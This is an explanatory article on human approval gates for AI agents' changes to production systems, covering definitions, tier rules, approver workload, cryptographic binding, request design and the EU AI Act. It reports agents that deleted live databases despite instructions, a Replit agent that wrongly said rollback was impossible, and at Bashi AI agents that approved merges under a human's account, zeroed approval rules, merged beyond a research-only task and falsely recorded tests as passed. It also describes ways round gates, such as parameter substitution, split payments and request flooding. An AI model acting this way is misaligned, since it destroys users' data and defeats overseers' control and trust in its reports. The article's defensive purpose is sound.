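# Human approval gates for AI-initiated changes to production systems

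## What an approval gate does

An approval gate stops a proposed change to a computer system from running until an authorised person approves it. Banks, hospitals and software companies have long required such approval for changes made by their own engineers, usually calling it change management. In the newer case, an AI agent proposes the change. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools.

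A production system is the running copy of software and data that customers or staff depend on. Engineers normally also keep a development copy for trying things out and a staging copy for rehearsing a release. Replit, whose platform builds applications from plain-language instructions, now states in its documentation that the published application uses a production database, while the project editor keeps using a development database.

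An AI-initiated change is any change to a production system where an agent chose exactly what to change, even if a person set the general goal. Examples include deploying new code, deleting a storage volume, and editing a rule that routes customer traffic. Reading logs is not a change, and most designs let agents do it without approval.

### One change request, from proposal to execution

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to tidy up the live orders database. The agent finds a column, discount_code, that the shop's web application no longer reads, and writes a migration (a short script that changes a database's structure) to drop it. Dropping the column would erase the discount code from every order the shop has taken. But the agent has searched only the web application's code, and a monthly finance job still reads the column.

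With a gate in place, the agent cannot run the migration itself. It submits a change request, a record of this one proposed change, and the request stays pending. The gate notifies the approver, in this case the engineer responsible for the orders database. She may also get the results of a dry run, which computes the migration's effects without applying them, and an estimate of the blast radius, meaning the systems, data and users that a faulty change could harm. She then approves the request, refuses it, or lets it expire. If she approves, a separate component, the executor, runs the migration with credentials that the agent has never had.

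Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial from a vendor of search and monitoring software, implements the approval gate as a single workflow step. At that step, the workflow stops and waits for a reviewer to fill in a form with one yes-or-no field and optional notes. If the reviewer approves, the workflow takes the action and then runs a query to check whether it helped; otherwise, it only records the decision. The step has no timeout, so it waits indefinitely unless the whole run has a time limit, which is 30 minutes in the tutorial. Elastic holds that silence must never count as approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation configure whether a request that times out terminates or stays on hold.

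An approval gate's effectiveness depends partly on what executes the change. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control layer for infrastructure agents, points out that authenticating a caller shows who sent a request but not whether anyone approved it. An agent that holds production credentials can use them without approval, and so can an attacker who misleads the agent by planting instructions in a log or support ticket. The gate then relies on the agent's good behaviour, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

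### Controls that resemble a gate

A "yes" typed into the agent's chat closely resembles an approval gate, but the model interprets what the yes covers. If the agent has asked "Shall I clean up the orders table?", a yes may or may not include dropping a column, and nothing outside the model determines which. Some tools do better because the software around the model halts the action until a person decides. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, makes every workflow submission wait for the user's confirmation, even when the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reserves the term runtime approval for mechanisms of this kind, the only category in its survey that pauses the agent so that a person can decide. Such a prompt works as a gate if the user has authority over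 the affected system and the agent has no other way to reach that system.

Code review is a different control from an approval gate, although the same engineer may do both. A reviewer reads source code before it joins the shared code base. A migration file accepted on Monday may run against the staging copy that afternoon and against the live database a month later, when the finance job has started to use the column again. Many of an agent's actions also involve no file to review. For example, one call to a cloud provider can delete a disk. The two controls merge in teams that practise GitOps, where accepting a file automatically changes the live system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage server clusters, accepts either an approval or a GitOps review for production changes.

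*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes approval before execution from review after it. An audit happens after execution, so it can't serve as a gate. Later review may still be the better choice for a change that someone can easily undo. For the dropped column, an audit would establish who did what, but the discount codes would already be gone.

The remaining option is an instruction in a prompt, such as "never change production without asking". Such an instruction is easy to write and often works, but it failed to prevent two well-documented deletions.

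### Replit and PocketOS

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and, Tom's Hardware reported, told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent deleted the live database anyway, on 18 July according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. The database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr counts eleven in capitals and says the platform then had no way to enforce a freeze. At the time, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

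Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, after the agent had wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that a Replit spokesperson confirmed both points. According to heise online, he permanently lost about 100 hours of work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive then announced separate development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that either would enforce a freeze.

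On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working on a staging task when it ran into mismatched credentials. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, and that volume held the database. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, that he had created the token only for managing web domains, and that the deletion took a single call and nine seconds. The agent's prompt prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, and Crane concluded that system prompts are advisory and do not enforce rules.

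Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same mechanism. The token gave access to the whole account, and the API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup and rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, all of it according to Abdelwahab and "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine reported that months of data could not be fully recovered, which matches Crane's post from before the recovery but not the outcome.

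A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the missing controls as narrow credentials, a confirmation step, separate backups and human approval of irreversible commands. It also wrongly calls the destructive request unauthenticated. Railway authenticated the request correctly but could not tell whether any person wanted it. A confirmation prompt in the editor might have caught this command, but the token would still have been in the file, where another script or agent could use it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives the general rule that no script, notebook or second agent should be able to avoid the approval conditions by taking another path to the same resource. Railway's eventual fix, a 48-hour delay on all deletions, makes mistakes recoverable without requiring anyone's approval.

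When asked afterwards for its reasons, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake is plausible. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a similar mix-up that July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and backups saved only part of the data. An approver who had read only "delete the staging volume" could have approved the PocketOS deletion in good faith.

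### Where approval sits in Google's autonomy levels

Site reliability engineers, who keep large services running, have begun to grade agents by how much they may do alone. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the scale that Google uses.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who carries out the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person |
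| L1, assisted | Automation | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Automation | Person | Automation |
| L3, high autonomy | Automation | Automation, for well-defined cases | Automation |
| L4, full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Automation, including novel incidents that take several steps |

A person approves changes at L0, L1 and L2, but only L2 needs an approval gate in the sense used here. At L0 and L1, the person who decides also makes the change, so no gate is needed between the two steps.

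Google treats L2 partly as a stage that agents pass through. Its incident agent, AI Operator, waits for a human engineer before critical operations but already acts alone on minor incidents. If the agent requests an L3 action and the separate system that executes changes detects raised risk or an abnormal state of production, that system lowers the request to L2 and sends it to a person. The level therefore depends on the action and the conditions at the time, and organisations usually set the starting level by sorting actions into risk tiers. The tiers in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* deny deletions in production outright, so a request to drop the column would not reach an approver if it counted as a deletion.

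### What an approval can prove

If the record for the orders migration ends with the word "approved", a reader might conclude that a person approved it, that she approved this exact migration, and that she understood what it would do. A gate can support one of these claims without supporting the others. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) finds that the public documentation of current coding agents mostly covers how to run, restrict or approve their actions, and gives no common definition of what a review or an approval is allowed to establish.

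Even in ordinary office conditions, a recorded approval may not mean that a person approved the change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology startup that had begun to require someone other than the author to review code before it could join the main branch. In 71 of the 263 merges that followed (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

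The claim that the executed change is exactly the one approved fails when something alters the request between decision and execution. *KedgeFlow* describes one form of this, parameter substitution, in which an agent with valid permission to take a test machine out of service uses it to target a production database machine. In the shop example, the engineer would have approved dropping discount_code, but the executor would drop customer_id.

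Understanding is the hardest of the three to ensure. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested several ways of displaying approval requests to simulated approvers, one of which was designed to decide from the agent's own explanation whenever the display included it. A trusted display of the action protected this approver against attacks only when the researchers left the explanation out. An accurate display therefore doesn't help an approver who relies on the agent's explanation instead. Because the researchers built in this behavior, the result doesn't show how many people behave that way.

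### Terms from cryptography and from detection

Cryptography can provide substantial evidence for the claims about the person and the exact change. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. The same migration always gives the same digest, changing one letter gives an entirely different one, and there is no known practical way to construct a second migration with the same digest. An executor can therefore recompute the digest just before it acts and stop if the result differs from the digest the approver accepted. This check supports binding, the property that an approval is valid only for the exact change the approver was asked about.

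A digital signature ties a message to a key. The approver keeps a private key secret, and the executor has the matching public key, which anyone may know. The approver's device combines the private key with the message, here the digest, to produce a signature. The executor can check the signature with the public key, which isn't enough to forge one. The check proves only that someone used the private key, so showing that it was the approver requires separate evidence.

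A copied signature is still valid, so an attacker or a faulty script could present last week's approval again, which engineers call replay. The usual defence is challenge and response. The gate sends the approver's device a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the device signs the nonce together with the digest. The gate rejects an old signature because it contains an old nonce.

An organisation has to look at approvers' decisions over many requests, some harmful and some harmless, to tell whether they understand what they approve. A signature cannot show that the approver understood the migration. The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses.

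An invented example shows how the base rate, catch rate and false refusal rate interact. Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests and the base rate is 2 per cent, so 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. If her catch rate is 80 per cent, she refuses 16 of the harmful requests and the other 4 run. If her false refusal rate is 5 per cent, she also refuses 49 harmless requests, so only 16 of her 65 refusals, about one in four, are justified. For a base rate b, a catch rate c and a false refusal rate f, the share of refusals that are justified is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f), which shrinks as harmful requests become rarer. Most of the refusals that the agent's users see will be unjustified, and they may well press her to refuse less. If she approves everything, she will make the right decision on 98 per cent of requests, but her catch rate will be zero.

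## Choosing which changes need approval, and whose

An organisation that runs an approval gate has to decide in advance which of an agent's requests will wait for a person. Its rules sort requests into three tiers: those the gate forbids, those it allows automatically, and those that need approval.

### Sorting requests into tiers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) puts the rules in a fixed order. The gate first checks the rules that forbid actions, which override all others, then the rules that allow them, and sends everything else to a person. An action nobody foresaw therefore goes to an approver instead of straight to production. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. In production, the rules also need to account for privilege and the current state of the system.

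A change is reversible in practice only if it can still be undone when someone discovers the error. The online shop could restore its dropped discount_code column from a backup, but the finance job that reads the column runs only once a month. If the shop keeps backups for two weeks, the last backup containing the column may be gone before anyone notices the fault.

The gate should estimate the blast radius from a dry run and from records of which services use which data, because the agent's description of the change may be wrong. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a dry-run mode in every Google system that agents are meant to operate. Dependency records are often incomplete, as the finance job illustrates, so not knowing what uses the data is a reason to ask a person.

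A gate needs a separate test for changes to privileges, because these can expand what someone may do later without having any immediate effect. Examples are a new access token, a looser firewall rule and an edit to the gate's own rules. An agent that could edit those rules could move its next request into the tier that needs no human approval.

Whether an action needs approval can change from one hour to the next with the state of the system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell (directing traffic away from one group of machines), which may carry little risk on a normal day but a high risk during a regional peak. Google's risk assessment therefore accounts for deployments in progress, open incidents, the time of day and how much of its allowance for failures a service has already used. The executor also checks that the action addresses an open incident and looks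 for other actions under way.

For the online shop, the rules might sort requests like this:

| Request | Main consideration | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one of twelve web servers on a quiet morning | Easy to undo, small blast radius | Allow |
| Restart the same server during a sale, with three others down | Current state | Ask |
| Drop the discount_code column | Hard to undo, unknown users | Ask |
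| Give the agent's account write access to payments | Privilege | Forbid |
| Delete the backups of the orders database | Removes the means of undoing other mistakes | Forbid |

Engineers at the shop may still delete old backups themselves. The rule only stops the agent from requesting the deletion, which makes sense where the harm from one mistaken approval would far outweigh the effort of doing the work manually.

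A language model is a poor choice for deciding the tier if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could cause it to rate a dangerous request as harmless. Amazon's AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore uses fixed rules to make the decision and lets a model provide only an assessment, which the rules check. The rules also need reliable inputs. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so a rule that relied on the agent to name the environment would have put the request in the wrong tier.

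Huang and Zhou would let low-risk actions proceed automatically, whereas AWS's baseline lets only reads proceed without approval and requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. The AWS baseline is a cautious starting point for a new agent, but when an agent requests many changes, it can cause the overload that AWS itself warns about, in which reviewers approve everything by habit.

### What to leave to technical limits

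Technical limits handle some risks better than an approver, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. They also reduce the number of requests that need human approval. Huang and Zhou point to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which can offer a fully automatic mode because a sandbox limits the damage the agent can do.

Narrow credentials are the most basic limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say agents must not hold their developers' standing access, and should receive only the permissions a task needs, when it needs them. The executor's credentials should be narrow too. An executor that only runs database migrations, for example, does not need permission to delete storage volumes.

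Rate limits cap how much an agent can change in a given time. At Google, the component that drains cells checks that enough capacity remains and applies a global rate limit, whether the caller is a person or an agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want the underlying tools to be incapable of taking down production on their own, whoever calls them. Such safeguards limit the harm if an approver misjudges a request to drain a cell.

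With delayed deletion, the system hides data immediately but erases it only after a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway adopted. This can move a deletion from the approval tier to the automatic tier if someone would notice the loss within that period. For the shop's finance job, 48 hours would usually be too short.

Separate backups cover the cases the other limits miss. They should be in an account that neither the agent nor the executor can reach, so that one mistaken command can't delete both the data and the backup. Someone also has to test restoring from them, because the tier rules count a change as reversible on the assumption that restoration works.

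### Counting small changes together

Rules that judge every request separately can miss damage that accumulates, a problem Huang and Zhou describe as actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. Suppose the shop lets its agent shut down an idle web server without approval. One shutdown is harmless, but ten in an afternoon leave only two servers for the evening's customers.

The remedy is for the gate to keep a running total of automatic changes of one type over a period, measured in servers, rows, customers or money, and require a person's approval when the next change would take the total over a limit. If the limit is two shutdowns in any 24 hours, the third request goes to an approver. The approver should also see the two earlier shutdowns, because the third looks as harmless as the others on its own.

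*Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a compromised agent that split a large payment into small ones. The agent succeeded every time when the gateway checked each payment separately, and never when the gateway checked their combined total.

An hourly limit misses changes that accumulate slowly, while a weekly limit sends more routine work to the approver, so a gate may need both. Each limit should also apply to the combined total for all agents that can reach the system. Otherwise, three agents that are each allowed to shut down two servers can shut down six.

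### How much an approver can read

The tiers determine how much reviewers have to read. Suppose agents at a company make 600 requests a day and a careful reading takes four minutes. Reviewing every request would take 40 hours a day, or five people reading for eight hours each. Reviewing 5 per cent of them, or 30 requests, would take two hours. For n requests a day, a gated share g and t minutes per request, the daily load in hours is ngt/60.

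Two hours is still a burden. Thirty requests spread over an eight-hour day interrupt someone every sixteen minutes, and agents tend to produce requests in bursts. For comparison, Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, counted a median of 6.5 approvals per engineer per day, excluding days with none, at a startup where agents wrote most of the code. The figure covers two engineers over less than three weeks, and Manji cautions that it doesn't show the pace was sustainable.

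Gating fewer requests makes the sorting rules more important, since an approver can't refuse a request that never reaches her. Suppose 12 of the 600 requests are harmful and the rules send her 9 of them. If she catches 80 per cent of the harmful requests she sees, she will stop about 7, or 60 per cent of all harmful requests. Reading more carefully could raise that number to 9 at most, and stopping the other 3 would require better rules.

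A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* shows the same trade-off. It assumed that each additional prompt in a session makes an approver more likely to approve without checking. Under the middle setting for fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when every action needed approval and in 31 per cent when only amounts and new payees did. But 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the narrower policy allowed without approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the simulation can't identify the right share of actions to gate. A team can get a better answer by sampling changes from the automatic tier each week and counting how many a person should have seen.

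### Capping pending requests

Even with good tier rules, an agent that is faulty or has been misled by an attacker can send an approver too many requests. The gate can cap the number of pending requests for each agent and each approver, merge duplicates, and suspend an agent after several refusals. Teams generally have to add these limits themselves. *Approve What, Exactly?* measured seven implementations of human approval in agent software, and none capped or slowed pending requests within a run.

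Caps reduce the danger without removing it, because they limit the number of chances to get a harmful request approved but don't lower the approver's error rate. In the same work's simulation, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded without caps and succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time with them. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so these percentages don't predict how people would perform. But any approver who makes mistakes faces the same problem. If each harmful request has an independent one-in-five chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 49 per cent with three requests and 99 per cent with twenty.

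Caps can also block legitimate requests. If one agent fills an approver's queue with routine requests, an urgent request from another agent can't enter it. A separate cap for each agent prevents this. The gate should also notify the agent's operator when a cap blocks a request.

### What DORA found about outside approval

Evidence from before AI agents suggests that adding approvals doesn't necessarily make production safer. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software teams since 2014. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) used about 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations to compare teams under four approval arrangements. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better at delivering software than teams that needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or change advisory board. Requiring approval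 only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

External approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed, which approval is meant to reduce. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* replicated the result with new data. Respondents whose organisations had formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and there was again no evidence of fewer failed changes.

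These correlations come from respondents' reports about their own teams, and DORA recruited the respondents through professional networks instead of drawing a random sample. Organisations with fragile systems may have introduced approval boards because changes kept failing, which would make the boards look worse than they are. The failure rate also gives every failure equal weight, so a board that prevented one disastrous deletion every few years would barely affect it.

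DORA's findings concern changes that people wrote, usually with colleagues nearby who understood them, so they do not show whether approval helps when an agent proposes changes, possibly hundreds of times a day and without anyone having thought them through. The findings are still a reason to prefer an approver who works on the system over a distant committee, and they are not evidence against requiring approval only for high-risk changes.

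### The reported rule at Amazon

In March 2026, several outlets reported that Amazon had introduced an approval rule for AI-assisted work. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relied on the Financial Times. The reports followed outages on Amazon's shopping site that an internal briefing linked to AI-assisted changes.

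Amazon called the claim about new approval requirements false, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing, and that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. That supports the claim that Amazon staff had at least suspected AI tools, but it doesn't establish that the approval rule existed, so the rule is not a reliable precedent for other companies.

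Amazon has confirmed that it introduced mandatory peer review for production access after a disruption to one AWS service in December 2025, which it attributed to misconfigured access controls. It did not say that the review applies only to work done with AI.

Amazon's account of the retail outages also illustrates a problem with sorting changes by who wrote them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer's change, but one based on reversibility and blast radius would have.

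### Choosing the approver

The approver should normally be someone responsible for the system the change would affect. The owner of the orders database is more likely than the web team to know about the finance job. She will also have to deal with the consequences, which gives her a reason to read the request carefully. If a change affects several systems, the request should go to the owner of the system it could harm most, and the other owners should at least have time to object.

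The person who set the agent's task should not approve its changes. That person wants the task finished and may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake. If the owner of the orders database asked for the clean-up, a colleague who also knows the database should decide. According to Manji, GitHub applies this principle to its own coding agent, where an approval from whoever requested the work doesn't count toward the required reviews.

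A founder working alone has no colleague to approve changes. A gate can still help by making the founder look at a deletion before it happens, but it doesn't provide an independent check, so delayed deletion and separate backups matter more.

Separating requester from approver also fails if agents can act through an approver's account, as they did in the 71 merges mentioned earlier at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup. Its technical lead, Manji, studied 786 code changes merged there between July and October 2026, at least 83 per cent of which involved agents. The engineering team had three people. No agent had its own GitHub account, so the agents Manji directed used his. One of them reviewed his colleagues' changes and submitted approvals in his name.

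Each of the 71 merges from 3 to 16 October had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's, which satisfied the repository's rules. Manji had made some of the approval decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which, so nobody can now establish who made each one. Some of the merges may have had proper human approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production.

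The approvals for the other 192 merges into the main branch in that period came from the engineers' accounts, but Manji couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals. One engineer said that review agents read the code and drafted the engineer's reviews, and that the engineer then checked their findings and made the decision. An engineer who works this way still decides, but may miss whatever the agents missed.

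Manji's account could also change the rules that governed it. On 29 September, a script run by an agent session set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told only to research and report had merged two changes. Manji concludes that agents need their own identities and that only people should hold credentials that can approve changes or alter the approval rules. Separate identities aren't enough on GitHub, because permission to propose a change also lets an account submit reviews, so the approval rule has to count approvals only from named people.

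The case covers one small company, and its author directed the agents he studied. It concerns code review, although changes pushed to the production branch deployed automatically. But the same problem can arise on any platform where agents use people's accounts.

### One approver or two

For the most dangerous changes, an organisation can require two authorised people to approve an action before it runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this dual authorisation in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST includes versions for privileged commands, system changes and deleting backups, and suggests rotating the duty among different people to make collusion harder. It leaves dual authorisation out of its standard baselines, so organisations adopt it where their own risks justify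 it.

Google calls its requirement for a second person's approval multi-party authorisation. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a second person can catch mistakes and deter insiders, and that an attacker must compromise more than one employee. An agent and its approver don't meet this standard, because only one of them is a person. Two accounts that the same person controls don't meet it either.

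The benefit of a second approver depends on whether the two judge independently. If each catches 80 per cent of harmful changes and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one refuses a harmful change is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. If each also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe changes, the chance that at least one refuses a safe change is almost 10 per cent. Total reading time doubles if both read every request.

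In practice the errors will often be related. Both approvers may read the same misleading summary, or each may assume that the other checked the details. Two people who rely on the same review agent can miss the same problems it does, as Manji's engineer might. The 96 per cent figure therefore applies to ideal conditions, and organisations get closer to it when the approvers know different parts of the system. For the shop's migration, the database owner and someone from finance would make a better pair than two database engineers.

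Two-person approval suits changes that are both hard to undo and wide in effect, such as deleting a customer database or changing who may approve changes. A second approver adds delay and review work, so requiring one for routine changes would leave approvers with less attention for the changes that need it most.

### Deadlines and emergencies

Every request needs a deadline, after which the gate rejects it. AWS lists approval steps without timeouts or a second contact among its common mistakes, because work stalls whenever the reviewer is away. It recommends passing an unanswered request to another reviewer or a manager, and usually blocking it if nobody responds. Whoever receives the request should know the system as well as the first approver does, or escalation becomes an easy way to get approval from someone less informed.

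The deadline should also reflect how quickly the evidence goes out of date. A dry run that lists the users of a database column may stay accurate for a day, while an estimate of spare capacity may stay accurate for only ten minutes. If a request is refused because its deadline passed, the agent can submit a new one with a new dry run.

Refusing unanswered requests by default can cause harm during an outage, because one of those requests might restore service. Organisations can prepare by putting a few reversible repairs, such as restarting a failed server, in the automatic tier. For anything else, a person needs a way to act without waiting for approval, which engineers call emergency or break-glass access. NIST warns organisations to weigh the risks of dual authorisation where safety requires an immediate response.

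Adkins, Beyer and colleagues advise restricting emergency access to a small group, monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly. Agents should not have emergency access, since an agent that could declare an emergency could approve its own changes. Google also gives its engineers an emergency "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw agents' permission to act without approval.

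Someone must then review what happened under emergency access, and that review can easily stay incomplete. According to Manji's records, scripts repeatedly switched off enforcement to merge individual changes during security repairs in late September and early October. Seventeen merges reached protected branches under deliberate exceptions, including the ten-second change of 29 September. People or agents approved 13 of them afterwards, but nobody approved the other 4. One script also recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not.

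Someone other than the person who used the access should review whether the emergency was real and whether the change should stay. The request should remain visibly open until that review is complete, and the review should have its own deadline. The organisation should treat frequent emergencies as a sign that its normal approval route is too slow.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Human oversight is also a legal duty for some infrastructure. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Oversight measures must suit the system's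 risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 requires approval before an action in only one case, remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A provider of infrastructure software could meet the article's general oversight duty with an approval gate, or with close monitoring and a reliable way to stop the system, if those suited the risk.

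The infrastructure category in Annex III of the Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's recitals, such components directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. An agent that tidies an online shop's database would therefore normally fall outside the category, as would many agents that deploy software in a data centre.

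The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them shortly before that date (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as machinery.

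Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that uses an approval gate to meet this duty must therefore choose an approver who understands the system and has the authority to refuse, not simply whoever is on duty.

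## Writing the request the approver sees

An approver has not watched the agent work, so even if she knows the system well, she has to judge the change from the request. Most agent products give her little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the typical prompt in the products it surveyed is one line of raw command text, and the default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and Manus are just a request to allow the action. Some products show the old and new text side by side for file edits, but not for commands.

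### When an accurate command is uninformative

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness. In 31 reports, one cause was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. One such prompt accurately displayed the command `python3 setup.py`, but a user who approved it allowed any code in the script to run.

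Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt that showed a dense line of shell script containing a file check, an edit and a search. The script's only effect was to replace one word in one file.

A command's effect depends on the code it calls and on the state of the system. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a command commonly used to delete the temporary files left over from building a program. Each project defines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it removes a build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which of these it will do.

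The 290 reports cover only cases that somebody chose to publish, so they do not show how often prompts are uninformative. Better prompts would not have helped in 80 of them, because the users had set the agent to run without asking.

### The fields of a change request

A request for a production change needs eight fields.

| Field | What it contains | Why the approver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact system, environment and object | An agent may believe that it is working on staging |
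| Current state | What is there now, and when the gate read it | The size of a change depends on the starting point |
| Exact change | The full command, or the old and new values | A summary can leave out the harmful part |
| Predicted effects | The results of a dry run | The command may not reveal what it does |
| Blast radius | The services, data and users that depend on the target | Harm often appears outside the target |
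| Undo | The steps, the time they take and the last date they will work | "Reversible" may mean ten seconds or two days |
| Evidence | The checks behind the other fields, and what they did not cover | A passed check may have no bearing on the risk |
| Expiry | When the request lapses | The other fields go out of date |

The gate should fill in the target from the connection the executor will use, because the agent's assumption about where it is working can be wrong, as it was at PocketOS.

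The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues support separate fields for blast radius and undo. Of the incident and attack reports that recorded the extent of the harm, 42 per cent described harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as damaged system files or leaked credentials. Of the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent described permanent loss, 29 per cent a recovery that took substantial effort, and 31 per cent an easy recovery. A yes-or-no field for reversibility would not distinguish easy recoveries from those that took substantial effort.

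*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that respond to security incidents, requires the agent to produce a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the analyst's ticket and runs with one click. This is a good rule for actions such as isolating a server, but a reversal script can restore a structure without its contents. For the orders migration, the obvious script would add the discount_code column back with every value empty. The undo field should state what the reversal restores and whether anyone has tested it.

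The evidence field needs the most care, because a list of passed checks can reassure approvers even when the checks could not have found the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw agents' work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A request can help by listing what each check covered and what nobody checked. If the tests cover only the web application, for example, passing them is little evidence that the orders migration will work.

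If reviewers or automated checks object to the change, their objections belong in the request as well.

### A poor and a good request for the orders migration

A poor request might read:

> Clean up the orders database by removing an unused column. All tests pass. Low risk. Approve?

The agent could write this request in good faith after searching only the web application. But the approver is supposed to check the conclusions "unused" and "low risk", and the request doesn't name the column or give her any way to do so.

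A good request for the same migration might contain the following (all the figures are invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Production orders database, table orders, column discount_code |
| Current state | 412,806 orders, of which 96,114 have a discount code; last new code on 3 August; read at 10:42 on 6 October |
| Exact change | ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN discount_code |
| Predicted effects | On a copy of last night's backup, the migration erased 96,114 discount codes, changed no other column and locked the table for 3 seconds |
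| Blast radius | The account finance_monthly read this column on 1 October and next runs on 1 November; no other account read it in the past 35 days |
| Undo | Restore the column from backup, about 3 hours, last tested on 2 September; impossible after 20 October, when the shop deletes the last backup that contains the column |
| Evidence | Database query log for 35 days; dry-run output; search of the web application's code; nobody searched the finance team's code |
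| Expiry | 16:00 on 6 October, or earlier if the table's structure changes |
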